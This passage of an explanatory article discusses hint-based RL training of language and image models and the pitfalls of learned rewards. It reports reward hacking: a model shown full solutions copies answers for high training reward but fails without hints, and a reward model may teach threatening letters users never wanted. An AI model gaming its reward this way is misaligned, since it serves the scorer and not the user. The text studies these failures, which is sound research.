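The gate can also pass a wrong answer. In the examples, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1. If every unguided answer scored 0 because of its formatting, a well-formatted wrong answer would outscore them all.

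On a 3B language model, RGPO averaged 26.8 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7 for GRPO and 21.8 for HINT. The comparison is rough because the figures for the other methods match those published with HINT in 2025, and the two projects used different training lengths and answer limits. In Phan and colleagues' own runs with a 2B vision-language model, RGPO reached GRPO's final accuracy in about a third as many training steps. When they always showed the model the full solution instead, it soon copied the answer in a few tokens, earning high rewards in training but doing poorly without hints.

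### When a learned reward stands in for the user

All these hint methods depend on answers that a program can check, and Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. For a request such as "write to my landlord about the broken heating", trainers usually rely on a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Suppose the exploratory prompt adds "mention legal action". If the reward model scores forceful letters higher, training will teach the language model to threaten landlords even when users only want a repair.

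A learned reward, unlike a check for objects and colours, can distinguish sunsets from daylight, but it may favour sunsets even though the user didn't ask for them. Suppose every picture in a group is correct and the reward model gives 0.9 to sunsets and 0.8 to daylight. With the earlier sunset rates of 10% and 90%, the expected push towards sunsets is +0.009 both with full importance weights and without any. Ordinary training on the user's prompt would have the same bias. The exploratory prompt would still make the problem worse if sunsets were so rare under the user's prompt that ordinary training would hardly ever sample one.

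Chae and colleagues give an example of a learned reward going wrong without any exploratory prompt. They trained an image model on "a dolphin riding a bike" with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. With ordinary sampling, the image model never produced a picture with a bike, and training changed the style of the pictures instead. Exploration helped because it produced pictures with a bike, which ImageReward could score higher. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that when the pictures in a group become too alike, training can stagnate or lead to reward hacking.

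Lian and colleagues' results show that a learned reward can keep rising after a more objective measure stops improving. They generated several pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and kept the one that ImageReward scored highest, with no rewriting or training. Going from 2 candidates to 8 raised the average ImageReward score from 1.26 to 1.44 and the GenEval score from 0.753 to 0.791. Going from 8 to 32 raised ImageReward again, to 1.53, but GenEval fell slightly, to 0.784. The extra candidates yielded pictures with higher rewards that, by GenEval's measure, matched the prompts no better. Training on the same reward would optimize for it much more strongly than choosing among 32 pictures does.

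Some requests also contain conditions that no scorer could verify. One test prompt describes a square room and an oblong hallway as the only spaces in a house. A single picture cannot show that there are no others, and perspective can hide the shape of a room. A rewrite that dropped "only" might not lower the reward.

A trainer can still look for carry-over without a better reward by training one model with exploratory prompts and another without them, generating pictures from the user's prompt with both, and having people or a vision model list everything in the pictures that the request did not mention. If sunsets become more common only in the first model's pictures, the exploratory prompts are the likely cause. If they become more common in both models' pictures, sunsets probably raise the reward, and changing how the trainer credits the samples will not fix that.
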